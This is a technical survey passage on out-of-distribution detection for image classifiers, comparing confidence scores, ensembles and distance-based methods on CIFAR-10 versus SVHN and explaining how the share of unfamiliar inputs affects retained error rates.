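Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log 10 or 2.30, when all ten classes are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so the rule discards predictions above a threshold instead of below it. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.6. If one other class has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If the other nine classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.55. Maximum probability cannot distinguish these cases. Computing entropy requires only one run of the network.

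Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

Engineers usually choose the temperature T on labelled images held back from training, so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. Changing T leaves the predicted class the same but changes every confidence, which also shifts the error-confidence curve. Choosing T requires one additional pass over the held-out images and fitting one number.

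Temperature can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits 5, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.987 at T = 1, and an image with logits 10, 7 and −5 has 0.953. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, because at such high temperatures the ranking depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, which is 3.3 for the first image and 6 for the second.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of M separately trained networks:

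p̄_k = [p_k(network 1) + … + p_k(network M)] / M.

The confidence is the largest of these averages. The table shows three invented members and one SVHN digit, with only three classes for simplicity.

| | Bird | Cat | Truck | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Member 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Member 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

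For the digit, the members' average confidence is 0.80, but the ensemble's is only 0.42 because the members have different top classes. For a photograph of a ship to which the members give "ship" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the ensemble's confidence is 0.90, the same as the members' average. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' average, and it is lower only when the members do not share a top class. If all three members gave the digit a 0.90 probability of "bird", averaging would not lower the confidence.

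Mutual information measures only the disagreement among members. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the members' average entropy, here 1.07 − 0.56 = 0.51, and it is zero when all members give identical probabilities. It can detect unfamiliar images less well than predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, fine-tuned a network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged over 500 sampled sets of weights. On SVHN, predictive entropy reached an AUROC of 0.911 and mutual information 0.790. A single fine-tuned network reached 0.908 with entropy, so averaging added only 0.003.

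An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and M times as much storage. MC-dropout needs only one trained network but runs it many times per image. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) estimates that training 50 networks for a CIFAR-10 ensemble would take about 400,500 seconds, or more than four and a half days. Its method creates ensemble members by altering one trained network, which adds at most about 100 seconds after training. The NTKGP ensemble adds a fixed random function to each member to make predictions less confident on unfamiliar images.

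Distance scores avoid the competition between classes altogether. The Mahalanobis score uses the network's internal features z(x), the numbers in a late hidden layer. A program runs all the training images through the network once and computes the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those averages. The score of a new image is

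M(x) = max over c of −(z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis confidence score is minus the squared distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, measured relative to the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1. An image two units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An image two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/1 = 4, because a deviation of that size is rarer for the second feature among the training images.

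An image can be far from all ten class averages. Scoring each test image takes one run of the network plus some matrix arithmetic. Distance predicts mistakes on familiar photographs less well than softmax confidence does, so some newer scores combine the two.

### Two early comparisons on SVHN

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the entropy of CIFAR-10 classifiers' predictions on SVHN images. They used a 20-layer network, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout with 128 samples per image. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on SVHN. The ensembles also had high entropy on SVHN and high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two methods that modeled uncertainty only in the last layer did worse than the ordinary network.

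A confidence threshold can separate the digits from the photographs only if the classifier's confidence differs between the two sets. High entropy on the digits is not enough to show this, because a large enough temperature brings the entropy of every prediction close to the maximum, including predictions for photographs that the classifier labels correctly. The comparison therefore shows only which methods give high-entropy predictions on SVHN.

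The poor last-layer results are compatible with the theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues, which shows that uncertainty in the last layer is enough to limit confidence as inputs move infinitely far from the training data. The theorem applies to bell-shaped weight distributions. Ovadia and colleagues tested last-layer dropout and a simplified distribution over the weights, on digits within the normal pixel range, so the theorem implies little about confidence on those images.

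Berger and colleagues measured separation directly in 2021. The table gives their results, averaged over three random starts of a WideResNet 28x10, a 28-layer network.

| Score | AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Cost beyond one trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.939 | 95.2% | None |
| MC-dropout | 0.945 | 95.6% | Several runs per image |
| Maximum probability at high temperature | 0.951 | 95.2% | Choice of T |
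| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 95.4% | Several networks to train and run |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 95.2% | A gradient and a second run per image |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 95.2% | One pass over the training images |
| Mahalanobis distance, ensemble | 0.987 | 95.4% | Several networks, each with a training pass |

ODIN's gain came mainly from slightly altering the images. That step alone reached 0.968, more than the full method.

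The ranking did not hold on chest X-rays. When fractures were the unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.580, maximum probability 0.678 and ODIN 0.841. A map of the network's internal features showed the digits separate from the CIFAR-10 classes, but the fractures overlapped heavily with the familiar X-rays. Berger and colleagues suspected that Mahalanobis distance did poorly because the X-ray network had many more features, but reducing the number made the score slightly worse.

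### Current results on SVHN

Much of the current work uses OpenOOD, a benchmark that fixes the image sets and provides trained networks, so that every method can start from the same classifier. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists two "near" sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and four "far" sets (SVHN, MNIST, Textures and the scene collection Places365). According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the near sets show objects like those in CIFAR-10, while the far sets differ in both content and low-level image statistics.

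Papers often report only the average over the four far sets. *BootOOD* (2025) lists 0.931 for KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images, and *Perturb and Correct* reaches 0.951. Training with extra unfamiliar images gives higher scores. *AOE* (2026) reports 0.960 for Outlier Exposure, an established method of this kind, and 0.970 for its own method.

For SVHN alone, the best results are close to perfect. *Halt the Hallucination* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. The third column of the table shows the percentage of SVHN digits that pass when the threshold retains 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the resulting share of digits among all retained predictions, assuming both full test sets are used.

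| Method | AUROC on SVHN | Digits retained | Digits among retained predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.913 | 59.7% | 62% |
| ODIN | 0.956 | 20.9% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.978 | 9.2% | 20% |
| kNN+ | 0.996 | 2.7% | 7% |
| CIDER | 0.997 | 2.9% | 7% |
| CER (the paper's method) | 0.991 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| PALM | 0.999 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

kNN+ is another nearest-neighbour method. CIDER and PALM train the network to group its features tightly by class. CER rejects some images at earlier layers, before the network has finished processing them.

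SVHN still separates weak methods from good ones. Maximum probability has an AUROC of 0.913, no better than in 2021, and every newer method beats it easily. But the last four rows are within 0.008 of each other, so AUROC on this pair no longer separates good methods from very good ones. The number of digits that pass still varies. CER has a lower AUROC than kNN+ but lets through about a fifth as many digits, which lowers the minimum possible retained error on the full mixture from about 7% to 1.4%.

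Differences between studies can be larger than differences between the best methods. For maximum probability on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Hein and colleagues measured 0.850, Bitterwolf and colleagues 0.919, and Berger and colleagues 0.939. Their networks and training procedures differed, so a small advantage for one method means little unless both methods are tested on the same network.

### A harder pair

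CIFAR-100 images are also small colour photographs of objects, so a CIFAR-10 classifier cannot reject them by the type of picture alone. In one comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.919 on SVHN and 0.878 on CIFAR-100. Their best combined detector, trained with a large collection of other small images, raised these to 0.997 and 0.951. At the threshold that retained 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also retained 0.7% of SVHN images and 24% of CIFAR-100 images. These results are somewhat optimistic because the extra training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

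A method can get better at rejecting SVHN digits while getting worse at rejecting CIFAR-100 images, so testing only on SVHN can hide the loss. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used a different collection, OpenImages, for the extra training, the output of a "background" class let through 2.4% of SVHN digits, compared with 47.9% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, it let through 72.0%, compared with 60.4%.

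*RankOOD* (2025) reports a similar reversal for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the unfamiliar set, CIDER scored 0.972 and maximum probability scored 0.784. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, CIDER fell to 0.676, below maximum probability at 0.785.

SVHN digits may be easy to detect partly because of simple image statistics. Peng and colleagues found that SVHN images have much less fine detail than CIFAR-100 images, as measured by the energy in their high spatial frequencies. A score that responds to smoothness could separate digits from photographs without using any information about the CIFAR-10 classes.

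An experiment by Hein and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class on images of blurred noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The training data contained no digits, yet mean confidence on SVHN fell from 0.800 to 0.263 and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981. On the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100, mean confidence stayed at 0.764 and AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

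Large pretrained models can still give high scores to unfamiliar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and treats the CIFAR-10 classes as familiar. Its method separates CIFAR-10 from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 1.000, but the AUROC falls to 0.918 on CIFAR-100, where 37% of the unfamiliar images pass the threshold that retains 95% of CIFAR-10. Part of this error may come from images whose unfamiliarity is disputable, such as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

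*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) warns that testing on a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, can produce biased and unreliable estimates of real-world performance. The reversals above support this warning. Results on SVHN are informative about digits and perhaps about other images with unusual statistics, but a study that makes a broader claim also needs at least one near set.

### Training or tuning on the test digits

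A detector trained with SVHN images can learn to recognise SVHN without getting any better at recognising unfamiliar images in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed this by training a detector to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN and then testing it on several datasets. The detector shared its internal layers with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Unfamiliar test set | AUROC of the detector trained on SVHN |
|---|---|
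| SVHN | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.552 |
| OpenImages | 0.486 |
| Classroom scenes (LSUN) | 0.373 |

The detector was perfect on new SVHN digits, close to chance on CIFAR-100 and worse than chance on classrooms. An ordinary classifier's confidence, with no special training, reached 0.878 on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to a training task that was too easy. Any feature that separates digits from objects solves the task, so the detector can do so without learning what CIFAR-10 photographs look like.

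On the mixed test set, a score like this would remove every digit, and the retained error would fall to the error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs alone. The curve would look almost ideal, but it would not show how the classifier handles kinds of images absent from its training data.

Tuning can also leak information, though less obviously. ODIN requires choosing a temperature and a step size, and some versions of the Mahalanobis score require weights for several layers of the network. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that works best on SVHN, the reported AUROC describes a detector fitted to SVHN. Hein and colleagues note that one earlier method used different settings for each test dataset and that another used a test dataset during training. Hein and colleagues avoided both practices, and Berger and colleagues tuned only on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

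The choice of tuning images can greatly affect how many unfamiliar images a detector accepts. Bitterwolf and colleagues tuned a published Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 once on OpenImages and once on 80 Million Tiny Images. At the threshold that retained 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector accepted 21% of SVHN digits when tuned on OpenImages and 40% when tuned on 80 Million Tiny Images. They used no SVHN images for tuning.

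Extra training images can also resemble one test set much more than another. In the CIFAR-100 results in *RankOOD*, Outlier Exposure scores 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.767 on CIFAR-10, slightly below maximum probability. The gap suggests that the extra images were similar to Tiny ImageNet. The average of the two scores is 0.883, well above the 0.803 for maximum probability, even though Outlier Exposure did not help on CIFAR-10.

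Keeping the test images separate makes the result fair, but the chosen settings may still fail on new data. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a method that moves each image's features towards a learned class before scoring it. With the same settings, one version improved AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the target benchmarks. Moving the features can raise the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. AUROC improves only if the move corrects the order of more pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images than it reverses, and this can vary between sets of unfamiliar images.

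## How the share of SVHN images changes the error rate

Mixing the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets fixes the OOD share at 72.2%. This share depends only on the sizes of the two test sets, so it does not estimate how often a classifier in use would meet an image from outside its ten classes. That rate could be one in a thousand in one application and one in three in another, and it could change from week to week.

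### The same classifier on different mixtures

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier in the worked example retains 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs, 100 of them mislabeled, and 10% of the digits. In the table, only the number of digits in the test set changes.

| SVHN images | OOD share | Digits retained | Retained error | Errors that fall on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,032 | 72.2% | 2,603 | 23.3% | 96% |
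| 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 11.0% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 16.7% | 200 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 101 | 1% | 10 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.1% | 0% |

The retained error falls from 23.3% to 1.2% as the share of SVHN images falls, with the same classifier and threshold. With both full test sets, nearly all the errors are SVHN digits, so the curve mainly measures OOD detection. At a share of 1%, most of the errors are misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs, so the curve mainly measures error detection. In this example, the two kinds of error are equally common at 1,000 digits, a share of about 9%.

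### A ranking that reverses

The share of SVHN images can also determine which of two classifiers has the lower error rate. Suppose that classifiers A and B each retain 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs. A mislabels 90 of its retained photographs and retains 10% of the digits, while B mislabels 270 and retains 5%.

| SVHN images | Error of A | Error of B | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,032 | 23.2% | 15.3% | B |
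| 10,000 | 10.9% | 8.1% | B |
| 101 | 1.1% | 3.1% | A |

To find where the ranking changes, it is easiest to count wrong answers per correct answer, which puts classifiers in the same order as the retained error. With n digits in the test set, A has 90 + 0.10n wrong answers and 8,910 correct ones, while B has 270 + 0.05n wrong answers and 8,730 correct ones. The two are equally good when

(90 + 0.10n)/8,910 = (270 + 0.05n)/8,730.

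Multiplying out gives 427.5n = 1,620,000, so n is about 3,790. The SVHN share is then 3,790/13,790, or about 27%, and both classifiers have an error rate of 5.0%. A has the lower error rate at smaller shares, and B has the lower error rate at larger ones.

For any classifier at a given threshold, the number of wrong answers per correct answer is

e_in/(1 − e_in) + [π/(1 − π)] × a_out/[a_in·(1 − e_in)].

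The first term counts misclassified photographs, and the second counts retained digits. Their sum is a straight line when plotted against π/(1 − π), the number of digits per photograph in the test set. Two different lines cross at most once, so the ranking of two classifiers can change at most once as the share of SVHN images grows. It changes only if one classifier makes fewer mistakes on the photographs it retains and the other retains fewer digits per correct answer.

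Real methods show the same pattern. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% SVHN. They measured the area under a curve of error against the fraction of inputs rejected, where a smaller area is better and each retained digit counts three times as much as a misclassified photograph.

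| Method | 25% SVHN | 50% SVHN | 75% SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.171 | 0.318 | 0.501 |
| Coupled loss | 0.175 | 0.287 | 0.460 |
| Decoupled loss | 0.182 | 0.294 | 0.467 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.179 | 0.312 | 0.492 |
| Plug-in rule with residual score | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.377 |

The coupled loss, the decoupled loss and Outlier Exposure all train on extra unfamiliar images. All three have a slightly higher error rate than maximum probability when a quarter of the test images are from SVHN, and a lower one when half or three quarters are. The plug-in rule, which Narasimhan and colleagues propose, has the lowest error rate of the five methods at every share.

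The evidence for this reversal is weak at an SVHN share of 25%, where the gaps are between 0.004 and 0.011 and Narasimhan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. At 50%, the interval for maximum probability was ±0.023, which is wider than any of those gaps.

Increasing the penalty for retaining a digit favours the same methods as adding more digits to the mixture. When both kinds of error carried the same penalty, maximum probability did best on the 50% mixture, with a score of 0.261, followed by Outlier Exposure (0.287), the coupled loss (0.296) and the decoupled loss (0.303).

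### How many digits researchers use

Researchers follow several conventions for mixing the two datasets. Van Amersfoort et al. and Berger et al. both use the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets. Van Amersfoort et al. adjust for SVHN's much larger size in one place, a histogram that shows each dataset's scores as proportions.

Narasimhan and colleagues remove images from the larger test set to get the ratio they want, which is one to one in their main experiments.

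*Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) averages results over repeated draws of 2,000 out-of-distribution images, which it describes as common practice. If 2,000 SVHN images are added to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they make up 16.7% of the mixture. The classifier in the worked example would have an error rate of 3.3% with this mixture, compared with 23.3% under van Amersfoort's convention and 11.0% under Narasimhan's.

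*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* shows why the ratio matters even within one plot. One of its methods was too computationally demanding to run on all the MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. The researchers halved both test sets for that method, which kept the ratio of digits to letters the same and made its error curve comparable with the others. The paper does not give the number of SVHN images in its plot for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

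A reader can often work out a missing share from the left end of the curve. The retained error there, R(0), is π + (1 − π)e, where e is the ordinary error rate on CIFAR-10. Solving for the share gives

π = [R(0) − e]/(1 − e).

In the worked example R(0) is 0.736 and e is 0.05, which gives 0.722, the share with both full test sets.

Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of SVHN images. Precision here is the fraction of accepted images that come from CIFAR-10, and adding SVHN images lowers it.

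With maximum probability as the confidence score, Cheng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.916 and a precision-recall area of 0.981, both averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. Berger and colleagues report a higher AUROC but a lower precision-recall area, 0.919. A likely reason for the lower area is that their tests included a much larger share of unfamiliar images, although the networks and test sets also differed.

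When the share of SVHN images is small, measuring a_out on every available digit and then putting the share into the formula is more accurate than drawing a small sample of digits. If the true value of a_out is 10%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points with 101 digits, 0.7 points with 2,000, and 0.2 points with all 26,032. Averaging over many random draws reduces the noise similarly but takes more work.

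### Reporting the three rates separately

The simplest remedy is to report a_in, e_in and a_out at each threshold. None of the three depends on the share, so readers can calculate the retained error for their own value of π. The next table does this for the worked example.

| Threshold | a_in | e_in | a_out | Error at 1% share | At 10% | At 50% | At 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 52.5% | 73.6% |
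| 0.9 | 90% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 discards 1,415 correct predictions in every column. The error rate falls by about 20 percentage points when SVHN images make up 72.2% of the inputs, but by only 1 point when they make up 1%. A reader who saw only the curve for the full test sets would overestimate the benefit of the higher threshold in applications where unfamiliar images are rare.

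Plotting one curve for each of several shares of SVHN images, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, is a good alternative when there is no room for a table. The plot shows whether the order of two classifiers' curves changes with the share.

Changing π in the formula assumes that the unfamiliar images are still SVHN digits. If an application receives unfamiliar objects instead, a_out may be much higher, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found with CIFAR-100 images. Each kind of unfamiliar image needs its own a_out.

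### When one fixed share is enough

Ignoring all this is arguably reasonable within a single paper. If every classifier is tested on the same mixture, any difference in error must come from the classifiers. The full test sets are also easy for others to reproduce, but a random subset is not unless the experimenter publishes the list of images.

This argument works when one classifier is better on both terms of the formula for wrong answers per correct answer. Suppose classifier C retains 9,000 photographs, mislabels 90 of them and retains 5% of the digits. It does as well as A on photographs and retains half as many digits. It retains the same fraction of digits as B but makes a third as many mistakes on photographs. C therefore ties with A for first place when the share is zero and ranks first alone at any higher share.

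The argument fails for A and B, because each is better on one term. A paper that used both full test sets would correctly report that B had the lower error on that mixture. A reader who chose B on that basis for an application with 1% unfamiliar images would get nearly three times as many errors as with A.

Keeping the share of SVHN images fixed within a paper doesn't make its error rates comparable with those from other papers, which may use a different share. The same classifier can have an error rate of 11% on an equal mixture and 23% on the full test sets.

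### Methods that take the share as a parameter

Some researchers build the share into the decision rule itself. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a cost to each possible outcome and derive the rule with the lowest expected cost. The rule retains a prediction on image x if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × [π/(1 − π)] × g(x) < ε₁.

- r(x) is the chance that the predicted label is wrong if the image is familiar.
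- g(x) is the density of unfamiliar images at x divided by the density of familiar ones. It is above 1 for images that are more typical of SVHN than of CIFAR-10.
- ε₁ is the cost of rejecting a familiar image, ε₂ the cost of retaining an unfamiliar one, and ε₃ the cost of rejecting an unfamiliar one.

Suppose an image has r = 0.05 and g = 0.5, and the costs are 0.5, 1 and 0. With both full test sets, π/(1 − π) is 2.6 and the left side is 0.05 + 1.30 = 1.35, so the rule rejects the image. At a share of 1%, the left side is only 0.055, so the rule retains it. The share therefore affects the best decision about a single image as well as the average error. When the share is zero, the second term disappears and the rule depends only on r(x), as in Chow's original method. A threshold on softmax confidence also has no separate term for g(x).

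Costs and shares are often unknown, so Franc and colleagues also describe a version that needs neither. The user sets a minimum for a_in and a maximum for a_out, and the best rule has the lowest e_in within those limits. If the share is known, they suggest setting a minimum for precision instead of a maximum for a_out.

The share of SVHN digits determines how strict the precision requirement is. Suppose a user wants to retain 90% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and wants at least 90% of the retained predictions to be for photographs. If the mixture contains both full test sets, the classifier can retain at most 3.8% of the digits. If the mixture is half digits, it can retain at most 10% of them, and if digits make up 1% of the mixture, it can retain them all.

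Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the fraction of all inputs that the system may reject. The effect of this limit also depends on the share of SVHN images. On an equal mixture, a system that must reject exactly half of its inputs could reject every digit and keep every photograph. With both full test sets, it would have to keep some digits, and at an SVHN share of 1%, it would have to reject almost half of the photographs.

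Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid a limit on total coverage for this reason, noting that the share is "unknown and often non-stationary in practice". They set a minimum for a_in and minimise

(1 − α)·e_in + α·a_out,

where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. This removes the share from the formula, but α now decides how much the digits matter. For classifiers A and B, the result is a tie at α = 0.29. A is better below that value and B above it.

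Franc and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method that learns only from familiar images can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar image. Their own method therefore also learns from unlabelled inputs, which an operator can collect by recording what the classifier receives in use.

Such a recording can also help estimate the OOD share. Narasimhan and colleagues train a network to distinguish images known to be familiar from those in the unlabelled recording. They use its output to estimate how common an image is in the recording relative to how common it is in the familiar data. For an image that could only come from the familiar data, this ratio equals the fraction of familiar images in the recording. If the ratio averages 0.28 over a set of such images, the OOD share is about 72%.

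The estimate requires some images that the unfamiliar source could never produce. This is plausible for CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN digits, but less so for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where a pickup truck could resemble images from both. Such overlap raises the ratio and makes the estimated OOD share too low. Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem. If 10 of 1,000 recorded images are unfamiliar, the estimated share is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

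## Which predictions count as errors: new classes, label shift and changed images

The retained error usually counts every retained prediction on an SVHN digit as wrong, because no CIFAR-10 label fits a digit. But the same rule gives badly misleading results for some other changes in the inputs, and researchers sometimes use the same name for changes that need different rules.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

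Suppose the inputs to a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes no longer match its training data. Users may have started to send house numbers, more cats than before, or out-of-focus photographs.

| Change | Example | What is different | Does a correct answer exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel class | A house number | The true class is not on the classifier's list | No |
| Label shift | Half the photographs show cats, up from a tenth | How common each class is | Yes |
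| Covariate shift | A blurred photograph of a cat | How the images look | Yes, "cat" |

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard definition of label shift: the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of images within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Its example is a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The program predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients in summer and for 5% in January. The disease has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still uses this definition.

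Strictly, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, p(x), that leaves the probability of each label for a given image, p(y | x), unchanged. Ovadia and colleagues use the term for corrupted test images whose true label is still one of the known classes.

Lipton and colleagues explicitly assume that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data. Their method weights each class by its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data, so the weight is undefined for house numbers, which never occur in the training data.

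### More cats, same classifier

Label shift can raise the retained error even though every image is of a familiar kind and the classifier has not changed. Suppose that 10% of retained predictions on cats are wrong, compared with 1% on the other classes, and that the threshold retains the same fraction of every class. If 10% of the photographs show cats, the retained error is

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.9%.

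If cats rise to 50% of the photographs, it becomes

0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 1% = 5.5%.

The error rate has almost tripled because a difficult class has become more common, while the rates within each class have stayed the same. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for images of a given class, a fixed classifier gives each answer at the same rate before and after a label shift, because its answer depends only on the image. The same argument applies to the decision to retain a prediction.

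A threshold usually removes more predictions from a difficult class. If the threshold retained 60% of cats and 95% of other photographs, with the same error rates among the retained predictions, the total error rate would rise from 1.6% to 4.5%.

An operator can estimate the new share of cats without labelling any images. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for 90% of cats and 1% of other photographs. If it now answers "cat" for 45.5% of all inputs, the share of cats, q, satisfies

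0.90q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.455,

so q is 50%. Lipton and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for all classes at once.

The method fails if the inputs include digits. Suppose 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of cats, are mixed with 1,000 digits, and the classifier labels 300 of the digits "cat". Then 20% of all predictions are "cat", and the equation gives cats a 21% share of the inputs. Cats are actually 10% of the photographs and 5% of all the inputs. An engineer who mistook the new classes for ordinary label shift would correct the classifier for an increase in cats that had not happened.

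### Is every answer about a digit an error?

The main argument for marking every retained digit wrong is that a person or program may act on the system's answer, such as "truck" for a house number. No CIFAR-10 class would be correct, so the system can avoid the failure only by abstaining, and a measure of its reliability should include the failure. Xia and Bouganis (2022) start from this argument in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They treat classification as the main task and want to reject unfamiliar images because acting on predictions about them can have bad consequences.

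Ovadia and colleagues, however, point out that fully out-of-distribution inputs have no ground-truth label to compare a prediction with. For SVHN they therefore reported confidence and entropy, which they could compute from the predictions alone.

Corrupted photographs still have true labels, so accuracy can be measured on them. One study altered the CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity each. As the intensity rose, accuracy fell and confidence matched it less closely. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

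Both sides want the classifier to be unsure about digits, but they disagree about whether an error rate is the right measure of this. In support of Ovadia and colleagues, the error count for digits does not depend on which labels the classifier gives them, so calling every retained digit a frog would not change the retained error. With no threshold, every CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of zero on SVHN, however confident it is.

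However, confidence and entropy alone do not show how many of the retained answers are unusable, which a person acting on those answers needs to know. Reporting a_out separately addresses both concerns, because it needs no true labels and contains all the information about digits that the retained error uses.

### Generalized selective classification

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) call images from novel classes "label-shifted". They state in their definition that the classifier always errs on such images because it can only output labels from its list. This is true of novel classes but not of label shift in the standard sense.

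They build a framework called generalized selective classification on this definition. It uses one threshold to reject three kinds of mistakes:

- wrong answers on familiar images,
- all answers on novel-class images,
- wrong answers on images affected by covariate shift.

Coverage and retained error use the same formulas as before, but the averages now include every input the classifier receives. A blurred cat keeps its label, so predicting "cat" still counts as correct. The framework therefore counts errors correctly, and only its use of "label-shifted" is misleading.

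Liang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using a large network with 88.8% accuracy. They compared maximum softmax probability with the gap between the two largest logits. The table shows the error rate among retained predictions, averaged over all coverages up to 10%, where at most the most confident 10% of predictions are kept.

| Test images | Maximum probability | Gap between top two logits |
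|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| With corrupted ImageNet images | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| With novel-class images | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| With both | 5.2% | 0.3% |

Novel-class images caused the largest increase in error. The error rate is much lower in the last row than in the third because novel-class images make up only 1.7% of the combined test set, compared with about 26% in the third row. The combined set has 17,256 novel-class images and 950,000 corrupted ones. If every image has the same weight, a single error rate for all three kinds of input therefore mostly reflects the corrupted images.

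A good OOD detector can still do badly under this framework. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues mixed ImageNet with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs meant to show other classes. A score called ViM separated the two sets better than the logit gap did, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.765. But raising the threshold reduced the retained error with the logit gap and increased it with ViM. ViM was worse at separating right from wrong answers on the ImageNet photographs, where most of the errors were. At 88.8% accuracy, the network misclassified about 5,600 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, while ImageNet-O has only 2,000 images.

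Xia and Bouganis saw a similar conflict with the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the energy score detected unfamiliar images better than maximum probability did because it gave misclassified familiar images higher scores. Those higher scores also made it worse at selective classification.

### When the rule for digits is applied to cats

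Marking every prediction wrong makes no sense when correct answers exist. On the test set with 50% cats, the retained error was 5.5%. Applying the rule for novel classes to these photographs because they are "label-shifted" would give an error rate of 100%, even if the model became better at recognising cats.

With covariate shift, the same mistake can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose the test set has 10,000 clear photographs and 10,000 blurred ones. Classifiers D and E each retain 9,000 clear photographs and mislabel 100 of them. D works well on blurred photographs, retaining 8,000 and mislabeling 160 of those. E has low confidence on most blurred photographs, so it retains only 1,000 and mislabels 100 of those.

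| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions retained | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct answers retained | 16,740 | 9,800 |
| Retained error using the true labels | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Retained error if every blurred image counts as wrong | 47.6% | 11.0% |

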